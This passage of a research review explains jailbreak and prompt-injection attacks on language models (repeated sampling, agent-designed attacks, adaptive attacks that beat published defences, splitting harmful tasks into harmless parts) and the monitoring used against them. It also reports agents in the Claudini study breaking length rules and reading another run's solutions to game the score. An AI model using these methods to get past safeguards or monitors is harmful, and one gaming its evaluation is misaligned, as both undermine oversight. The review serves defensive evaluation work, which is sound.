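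For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the estimated leak roughly halved the number of queries needed. An attack that kept paraphrasing the request without using the replies showed no such pattern and needed far more queries. Any flaws in the theorem don't affect these measurements, but the measurements are limited because the experimenters had to estimate the leak with another trained model and stopped every attack at 2,000 queries.

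A provider can therefore slow an attacker's search by returning less information, and can go further by hiding or falsifying feedback. This makes the model less useful to honest users, since developers use token probabilities and readers use visible reasoning to check an answer. The experiments also found that less random output leaks less information. But an attacker who can try often enough may succeed without learning anything from the replies.

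### Repeated sampling

The simplest search skips the update step. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took a forbidden request, made random changes that kept it readable, such as altered capitalisation, and sent version after version until one got a harmful answer. Because models also choose their words partly at random, each attempt could produce a different answer.

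"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested eight models on 159 requests and counted an attack on a request as successful if any attempt produced relevant harmful information, even if incomplete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. With random changes to the prompts, it answered 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, a run of 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

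These models are now old, and the experiment matters mainly for the shape of the curve. If every attempt on every request had the same chance of success, the curve would follow the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n and shoot up towards 100%. It climbed much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fits it well:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate per request, N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28. A curve through them would give a success rate of 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts raises the success rate by less than the one before, but the rate keeps rising.

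Averaging over requests of different difficulty can produce a slow climb of this kind. For example, each attempt might have a 10% chance of succeeding on half of the requests and a 0.01% chance on the other half. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker would have succeeded on nearly all of the first half and 1% of the second, or about 50% overall. After 10,000 attempts, the total would be 82%, with almost all of the increase coming from the harder requests.

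A power law would let a provider test with 1,000 attempts and forecast the result of 10,000. Hughes and colleagues did this with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, but their forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that b grows slowly with the number of attempts, which could explain the low forecasts, because the share of unbroken requests would eventually shrink faster than a fixed power law predicts. He fitted his alternative model to at most 100 changed versions of each request, and it predicted results at 10,000. He tested it only on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In most tests he also added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which a user of a hosted model cannot do.

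Finding a working variant through repeated attempts depends a good deal on luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful variant again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. That low rate doesn't matter to an attacker who needs the answer only once. Blocking the exact text that got through achieves almost nothing for the provider, because thousands of other variants were almost as likely to work.

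*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated sampling works only if the request or the target varies at random. Otherwise, 10,000 attempts give the same result as one. In the 2024 experiments, repeating the same request did much worse than changing it at random. On text requests to three leading models, the random changes raised the success rate after 500 attempts by a factor of between 3.5 and 22. When the experimenters also turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, repeating the same request more times hardly improved the results.

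Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests and measured a 100% success rate with a check that looked only for refusal phrases. Such a check counts a rambling or empty answer as a success, and with enough attempts one is bound to appear. The rate fell to 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers, and to 42% in an informal review by hand. Even 42% is high for unchanged requests, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

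Attackers can also add a known jailbreak method to the random changes. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the attempts needed to succeed on 74% of the requests from 6,000 to 274.

### Agents that design the attack

In all these searches, a person designed the algorithm and a program ran it. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed the algorithms instead. The agent, which was Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs, received the code and results of 33 published attacks, mostly derived from the 2023 gradient attack. It also received a program that tested any new algorithm within a fixed computing budget. About 100 times per run, it read the results so far, wrote a new algorithm and tested it. The researchers could step in if it got stuck or cheated.

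One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm got 48% of these past the classifier, while the best algorithms from two independent agent runs got 75% and 80% past it. The published algorithms had reached a lower loss than the agent's on the request used for development, so the agent's advantage was that its algorithms carried over better to new requests.

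The other target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, was trained to resist prompt injection. The agent developed its algorithms without access to it, by trying to force three small, unrelated models to output random tokens. Its best algorithm then made Meta-SecAlign output a word of the attacker's choice in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. Forcing one fixed word is much easier than getting an agent to send out someone's data, so the 100% success rate does not apply to real data theft.

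The agents mostly merged parts of published algorithms and tuned the settings, and their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search improving again. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only the 2023 attack and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full library. *Claudini* suggests that the set-up may partly explain why the agents invented so little, because they could test only complete attacks and not half-formed ideas.

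The agents also gamed the score. Late in one run, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points, which improved its results on the development request but not on the held-out ones. A GPT-5.5 agent discovered that a Claude run was using the same processors, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

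Agents can reduce the work of adapting an attack even without inventing new techniques. When researchers broke published image defences between 2018 and 2020, experts studied each defence and adapted known techniques to it by hand. The agents in *Claudini* recombined known techniques well, with little human work after the set-up. Running a finished algorithm also takes little computation. The tests on the OpenAI classifier allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack, which would take about five minutes at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of one data-centre graphics processor.

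The saving is largest for attackers who have the target's weights. All the algorithms in *Claudini* need gradients, and even on Meta-SecAlign the researchers ran them again with full access to the model. The algorithm carried over from one model to another, but that doesn't show that a finished string would work on a model nobody outside the company can inspect. Against a hosted model, an attacker can have an agent improve the algorithm on an open substitute, but must then rely on the resulting strings transferring to the target, which is as uncertain as it was in 2023. The alternative is to search the hosted model directly, by evolution, repetition or hand, which sends every attempt to the provider.

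## What defences are worth once the attacker adapts

Most new defences for language models come with a test in which almost no attack succeeds. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, using the search methods they thought most likely to beat each one. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

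### Twelve defences, two kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office work, such as answering messages and arranging meetings, while an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. The static attack was a template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack was an evolutionary search with up to 800 queries for each of 80 tasks.

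The table gives success rates per task and the share of ordinary work the agent still completed. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last column, which repeats the adaptive test with GPT-5 Mini. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama that was also a target in *Claudini*, replaces Gemini in its own row.

| Defence | Kind | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
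|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% | – |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
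| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A static test on that model would have given all seven add-on defences a perfect score, even if some of them did nothing.

Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as low as 1% with static attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of Meta-SecAlign, which let only 5% of the template attacks through by itself. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced even the static rate. The adaptive search succeeded on only 47% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

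The other four defences were tested on different benchmarks, mostly the ones their designers had used, so their results are not comparable with those in the table. Attacks succeeded on 98% of forbidden requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, both of which are meant to prevent jailbreaks. StruQ, which is meant to protect against injected instructions, failed in every case. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker switched the model to a different task, and the model performed that task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

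Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection that arrives later can't change the plan. They note that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. Their results therefore apply to defences that try to spot an attack in the text or keep the model from obeying the attacker.

### Why each kind failed

Prompting defences add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both remind the model of its real task, but a reminder doesn't help when the attacker's action looks like part of that task. Many successful injections presented the action as a required step, such as a compulsory check before the agent could continue.

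RPO uses a gradient search to find a protective prompt that works against a collection of earlier attacks. In the tests, the same kinds of attack worked with prompting defences as without them.

The training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign) teach a model to resist examples of attacks that the developers generated before the new attacker started work. The model did not learn a general rule from these examples. Most of the successful attacks imitated messages from the system's operator. Image researchers had already found that adversarial training produced real robustness only when the trainer kept generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier, and then only against that type of attack.

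Three of the four filters are small classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, while the design of the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is not public. The injections that got past the filters often read like routine company policy. Whether such a note is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a filter that sees only the text can't determine either. A stricter filter would catch more of these injections but also block more legitimate policy notes. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary work with either PIGuard or Protect AI in place.

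The search also received each filter's confidence score, which a provider need not reveal, so the filter results are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user could achieve. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, partly because they are easy to add.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of an injection. The successful attack redefined the terms of the model's task, so that the model produced the attacker's result without being told to abandon the task.

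MELON runs the agent twice, once on the user's request and once on a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs take the same action, the action probably came from the material rather than the user. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only in the first run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search for injections succeeded on 95% of tasks when it had a description of MELON and on 76% when it had none. Keeping the design secret therefore prevented the attack on only about one task in five.

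People also broke the defences in the contest with more than 500 participants. They attacked five of the defences without knowing whether one was in place, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

The organisers ran each of the five scenarios on six models, with and without its defence. In 17 of these 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. This doesn't show that the defences helped attackers, because contestants could choose which challenges to attempt, and the extra points for shorter attacks gave them a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of one that worked. With MELON, the success rate was lower in five of six comparisons, the best record of any defence.

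### What each further attempt adds

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in language models before Nasr and colleagues did. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they tested eight defences and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%. In most cases, detectors caught almost none of the adapted attacks. Two of the defences were designed to counter the garbled strings that gradient attacks produce. One flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other paraphrases the input before it reaches the agent. Zhan and colleagues used agents built on small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their exact rates are weak evidence about today's hosted models.

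Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how attackers' success grows with more attempts. Their benchmark, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, has 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker tries to extract a previous user's password from a coding assistant's context. In another, the model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes an author's reply to the reviewers. A program checks the output for a specific failure, such as a leaked password or a wrong verdict.

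Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in every combination, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 battles. A battle ended at the attacker's first success or after 15 rounds. The attacker could read its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defender received each attempt as a new conversation. The table gives the share of battles that the attacker had won by each round.

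| Rounds | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Stopping the test after one round would have made all three models look nearly perfect. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues capped the test to save computation. Their conference abstract gave somewhat higher figures, between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15 rounds.

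Retrying alone would not explain the increase. If every round had the same independent 0.3% chance of success as the first, the attacker would have won about 5% of battles after 15 rounds, less than half the actual figure. A separate experiment on three scenarios directly tested the effect of learning. Given 15 attempts per battle, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could read their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they couldn't.

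Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles, much as a static test reuses old attacks. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. A model can therefore do well on old attacks simply because the attackers developed them against a different model.

Results also differed widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a larger repeat of the password scenario, Opus leaked the password in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3. In the conference scenario, Gemini accepted forged review scores in 26 of 60 battles and Opus in none. An attacker who can choose the scenario will pick one where the model is weak, so a provider can take only limited reassurance from a low average.

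The success rates here are far lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, but the two studies don't contradict each other. A battle allowed 15 attempts instead of 800, and the attacker was a general-purpose model that sometimes refused to write attacks. The models and tasks also differed.

### Defences that held in their designers' tests

Some recent papers report a defence that survived an adaptive attack. The value of that result depends a good deal on who designed the attack and what the attacker could do.

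In the simplest case, Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling the model to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradict it. An Opus attacker then won 70 of 270 battles across six scenarios, down from 110. In the two scenarios with forged authority, its wins fell from 23 of 90 to none. In the password scenario, it won 18 of 45 battles both with and without the paragraph. The paragraph helps where the attack depends on a late contradiction, and an attacker who knew the rule could look for an attack that doesn't need one.

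A more elaborate defence, CodeShield, addresses a weakness in some code-generation interfaces. These interfaces let the user restrict the model's output to the grammar of a programming language, which prevents syntax errors but also rules out a refusal in plain English. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that the restriction raised the attack success rate on ten models by more than 30 percentage points on average.

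CodeShield trains the model to respond to such a request with harmless, unrelated code. Its designers report that this reduced the success rate under attack to below the rate without any attack, with only a small loss on ordinary programming tasks. They anticipated that an attacker might tighten the grammar to exclude the safe response. A fixed response, such as a comment declining the request, would be easy to exclude, so they trained the model on varied code, so that a grammar excluding it would also exclude much of what a malicious program needs.

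The attacker in that study could write any prompt and supply a grammar, but could not change the model's weights. This assumption is reasonable for a hosted model, but less convincing for the study's other setting, where people run the model on their own machines and can retrain it to remove its refusals.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, assumed a stronger attacker, with full access to the model and the detector. They first attacked existing detectors that read a model's internal states. One of these, HiddenDetect, looks in certain layers for a pattern associated with refusals. The attacker added a term to the gradient search that penalised this pattern. To succeed, an attack has to jailbreak the model and also escape detection, so the paper multiplies two rates:

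evasion success = attack success × (1 − detection rate)

When HiddenDetect was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, attempts to evade it succeeded 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% of the time on Vicuna, a small open model of the same period.

The MTK detector records which harmless prompts a given prompt most resembles at each layer of the model. Jailbreaks tend to start close to harmful requests and move towards harmless ones, while harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts. On Vicuna, MTK still caught 85% of the attacks adapted to evade it. If attempts are independent, an attacker who gets 15% of prompts past the detector needs about seven tries on average, provided that each of those prompts also jailbreaks the model.

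The designers of CodeShield and MTK built the attackers used to test them. The MTK attack started from a gradient search, a method that Nasr and colleagues call unreliable on language models. Almost all the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed an adaptive test by their own designers. This doesn't make either new result wrong, but both defences need testing by an outside attacker with time and a reason to succeed.

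### Does a powerful attacker exaggerate the risk?

One could object that few providers will face the kind of attacker these tests simulate. Many people who misuse a chatbot won't read the paper describing a defence or train a second model to attack it, and they may move on to an easier target after a few refusals. A 95% success rate under ideal conditions is therefore a poor guide to how much misuse a provider will see.

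Nasr and colleagues reply that they were asking whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle and give the attacker plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the defence's strength rather than one attacker's limits. A defence may still rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but the computation needed to break it must be infeasible for every attacker.

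The same experiments also give a rough measure of how much harder each defence made the attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries for each task it broke with no defence, 14 with either of the prompting defences, and 46 with PIGuard, the highest figure on that model. These medians exclude the tasks on which the search failed, but they show that most successes took few queries.

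The objection applies more strongly to other parts of the set-up. The search had access to filter scores, and nobody closed the attacker's account after 20 suspicious requests. The tests measured the defences without the monitoring that a provider would normally run alongside them.

### Robustness as expert time and money

Another approach is to assume that a skilled attacker will eventually succeed and measure how much work that takes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) does this using experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it examined, and the jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

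The report compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes this kind of progress to additional layers of safeguards and faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers find.

The two figures measure somewhat different work. On the earlier model, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, whereas the later model required a new jailbreak. Part of the fortyfold gain may therefore come from closing known holes, which is valuable but doesn't make new ones harder to find. Both figures also come from skilled testers. The institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack, although a novice could use someone else's finished jailbreak without that skill.

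The same model can resist jailbreaks well in one area and poorly in another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives an example in which a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours and one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Developers often put their best safeguards around a narrow set of dangerous subjects. Some of these subjects also have few innocent uses, so strict blocking stops fewer legitimate requests.

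More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The resources a developer devotes to safeguards appear to matter more. Publishing a model's weights removes much of the benefit of those safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch off external filters, and the developer can't patch downloaded copies.

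Newer results show the same uneven progress. In 2026 the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures robustness as an attacker's estimated cost in dollars. In July 2026 the research organisation tested four models on chemical, biological and cyber misuse and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Costs across the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

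The $14,000 is a lower limit on what these testers would have needed, and a better method could reduce it. Hours of expert work may also become a poorer measure as attackers automate. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

All these figures measure the effort needed to find a first jailbreak. They leave out the effort needed to revive a blocked exploit, which matters to a provider that keeps patching. An attacker whose exploit has just stopped working already knows a good deal about the target. In the Go experiments, further training revived a beaten adversary with 8% of the computation used for the defence. A provider would learn more by measuring both the time to the first jailbreak and the time to a working variant after the fix.

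Delay can be valuable even if every safeguard eventually fails. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can postpone when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

### What an evaluation has to state

A success rate means little unless readers know what access the attacker had, including whether it could start new conversations as well as whether it had the model's weights and output scores. In an experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, and the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17. When they also told the attacker that it was in a continuing conversation, it won only 8. An attacker who can open a new conversation after every refusal can avoid this disadvantage, so evaluators should report whether the attacker could do so.

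Evaluators should include queries, computation and human time in the attacker's budget, and report results at several budgets. In the 945 battles, the same models would have looked different depending on whether the rates were taken after 1, 5 or 15 rounds. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, the test ended before the attacker ran out of ideas. Evaluators should also state whether they count attempts or tasks, and how they identify a success. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole output for forbidden information instead of only the expected places, their count of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152.

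A strong attack can still be static, meaning that it wasn't adapted to the defence it faces. In one test from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the testers optimised attacks against Gemini without a defence, then ran the finished attacks against Gemini with one. They correctly called this test non-adaptive, since the search never encountered the defence. Evaluators should report what the attacker knew about the defence, what the attacker changed in response to it, and whether the people who designed the attack also built the defence.

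Nasr and colleagues consider withstanding automated attacks necessary but not sufficient. They advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to make it easy for outsiders to try. Even then, a test can show only that the attackers who tried failed within their budget.

A defence can stop every attack by blocking everything, so its evaluation should also measure false positives. The harmless test set should include requests that look dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about how shoplifters operate. On Llama 2, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. At a 5% rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

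Strong defences don't always make a model less useful. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which teams built defences around the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. Attackers won 5.7% of battles against the best defence and 32.2% against the worst. The median team passed 99.1% of its harmless tests when allowed retries, and teams with stronger defences did about as well on these tests as the others. However, the harmless tests came from different scenarios than the attacks, so they could have missed cases where a defence blocks legitimate work on the tasks it protects.

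## Detecting a search while it is under way

An attacker who searches a hosted model directly has to send it every attempt, and most attempts fail. Before one works, the provider has usually received a series of related requests, many of which the model refused. Stateful detection looks for such a series by comparing each request with earlier ones, whereas the filters in the previous section judge one input at a time. For example, a pupil who asks the homework assistant for the answers as a play, then a poem, then a puppet show is easy to recognise from the sequence, even if each request looks innocent.

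It cannot catch an attacker who tunes a string on an open model and sends only the finished version.

### Near-copies of an image

Much of the early work was on image classifiers. An attacker with text-only access starts from a picture and changes it slightly, over and over, using the classifier's answers as a guide. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that works on each account in four steps:

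1. A neural network converts every image the user sends into a list of 256 numbers, called an encoding, and the detector stores it.
2. When a new image arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored encodings and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the image. The threshold is set so that 0.1% of ordinary images, sent in random order, would be flagged.
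4. The provider closes the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries.

Comparing pixels directly would not work well, since shifting a picture slightly changes almost every pixel. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images, with the loss

L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are encodings of two versions of the same picture, and e₃ and e₄ are encodings of two different pictures. The first term pulls e₁ and e₂ together, and the second pushes e₃ and e₄ apart until the distance between them is at least m.

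Two standard attacks still succeeded every time against this defence. One needed about 14,700 queries on average and set off 288 detections, and the other needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377. The attacker loses an account with each detection. At an assumed 5 dollars per account, a single misclassified image would cost 1,440 dollars with the first attack and nearly 32,000 dollars with the second.

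Chen and colleagues also attacked their own detector by rotating, brightening or otherwise disguising each query, so that successive queries looked less alike. Disguised with simple image changes, the attack that needs more queries either failed or still set off at least 100 detections on average.

The detector cleared its memory of an account after each detection, which left it vulnerable to attackers who carry their progress from one account to the next. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed such an attacker in *Blacklight* and compared each image with earlier images from any account. Their system computes one-way hashes from samples of the image. These are short strings that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and a small set of them serves as the image's fingerprint. Two versions of a picture share most of their hashes, so the system can detect them by counting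 matches in a table.

Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries. When it also refused to answer the queries it flagged, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% under the earlier detector. An attacker with spare accounts can continue the search after a ban, but not without answers.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that later attackers adapted to image detectors of this kind and got past at least some of them.

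### Why language is harder

An adversarial image has to stay close to the original picture, so the attacker has to send near-copies, but jailbreakers can reword their prompts freely. A fingerprint that ignored capitals would probably catch some of the random changes in the Best-of-N experiments. However, a request for a play and a request for a radio script may share almost no words even when the attacker wants the same answers from both.

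A detector can compare the meanings of requests instead of their wording, but honest users also send requests with similar meanings. A whole class may ask about the same homework, and a developer may test hundreds of small variations of one prompt.

Defenders also have less time to react. The 2019 image detector needs at least 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything. Successful evolutionary searches against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries, so a detector that waited as long would miss most of them.

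### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Attackers can also avoid refusals by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, as Glukhov and colleagues warned. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite a case from an OpenAI threat report in which people applying for jobs under false identities asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any applicant might.

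To measure how much such splitting helps, they generated thousands of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and kept the 50 (about 1%) that strong models refused and weak models got wrong. A weak open model split each question, a strong hosted model answered the parts, and the weak model combined the answers. The attacker could make 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly on four of the seven models tested.

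| Hosted model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, the hardest model to jailbreak. It added less on models that already answered readily.

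The split requests were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. The test was demanding because the harmless prompts came from less dangerous questions on similar subjects.

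Splitting a harmful task into parts takes little skill. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), GPT-4o split 253 harmful tasks for AI agents into an average of six parts each, given only the task and a description of the setting. The researchers then ran three safety classifiers on each part separately to check that it looked harmless.

One response is a sequential monitor, which rereads the whole conversation each time a message arrives and judges the requests together. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed such a monitor for split tasks in 2025. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations, including sequential ones, on about 6,200 conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Some conversations contained split tasks and others prompt injections.

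They also asked whether the alarm came at a useful time. In one example, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the theft. Pramod and colleagues call the period in between the harm window, W. If t is the message at which the monitor first raises an alarm, the aim is to

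maximise P(t in W | harmful conversation), while keeping P(any alarm | harmless conversation) ≤ 0.1

Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless conversations well, with AUCs of 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on injections. But on split tasks every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm inside the window, even though the window was typically ten messages long, compared with two for injections. A monitor with a high AUC can therefore still fail to prevent the harm. The conversations were partly artificial, since the same language model wrote the agent's messages and, for split tasks, its tool results.

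### From one account to many

Attackers can spread the parts of a task over several conversations, so a provider may need to monitor the whole account. If the provider does this by giving a classifier only the user's most recent requests, an attacker can send enough harmless requests that the classifier no longer receives the incriminating ones.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old they were, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC on split tasks rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller classifier it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge has to be good at connecting the prompts.

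Most alarms were still wrong. When one prompt in 100 was harmful and the detector was set to catch 90% of the harmful ones, about 13% of its alarms were correct, compared with 1.5% when prompts were judged one at a time.

A determined attacker can also spread the search over several accounts. Each new account takes effort to set up and may need a new payment method, and switching between accounts may itself look unusual. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to get, for example with stronger identity or payment checks.

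*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against thirty targets around the world. The attackers' software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

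To study such attacks, the researchers built one. The supervising model, gpt-oss-120b, received a security challenge and gave small parts of it to GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts, describing each part as ordinary engineering work. It solved none of the hard challenges alone, but 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

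One defence looks for connections between accounts as requests come in. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then encodes the request and assigns it to the nearest group of similar requests, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Comparing a request with a limited number of group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. If the request is highly suspicious, or its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse.

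The researchers hid the attacks among harmless conversations and compared this system with the ordinary monitor. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
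| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor, because the language model reviewed few of them. But the advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

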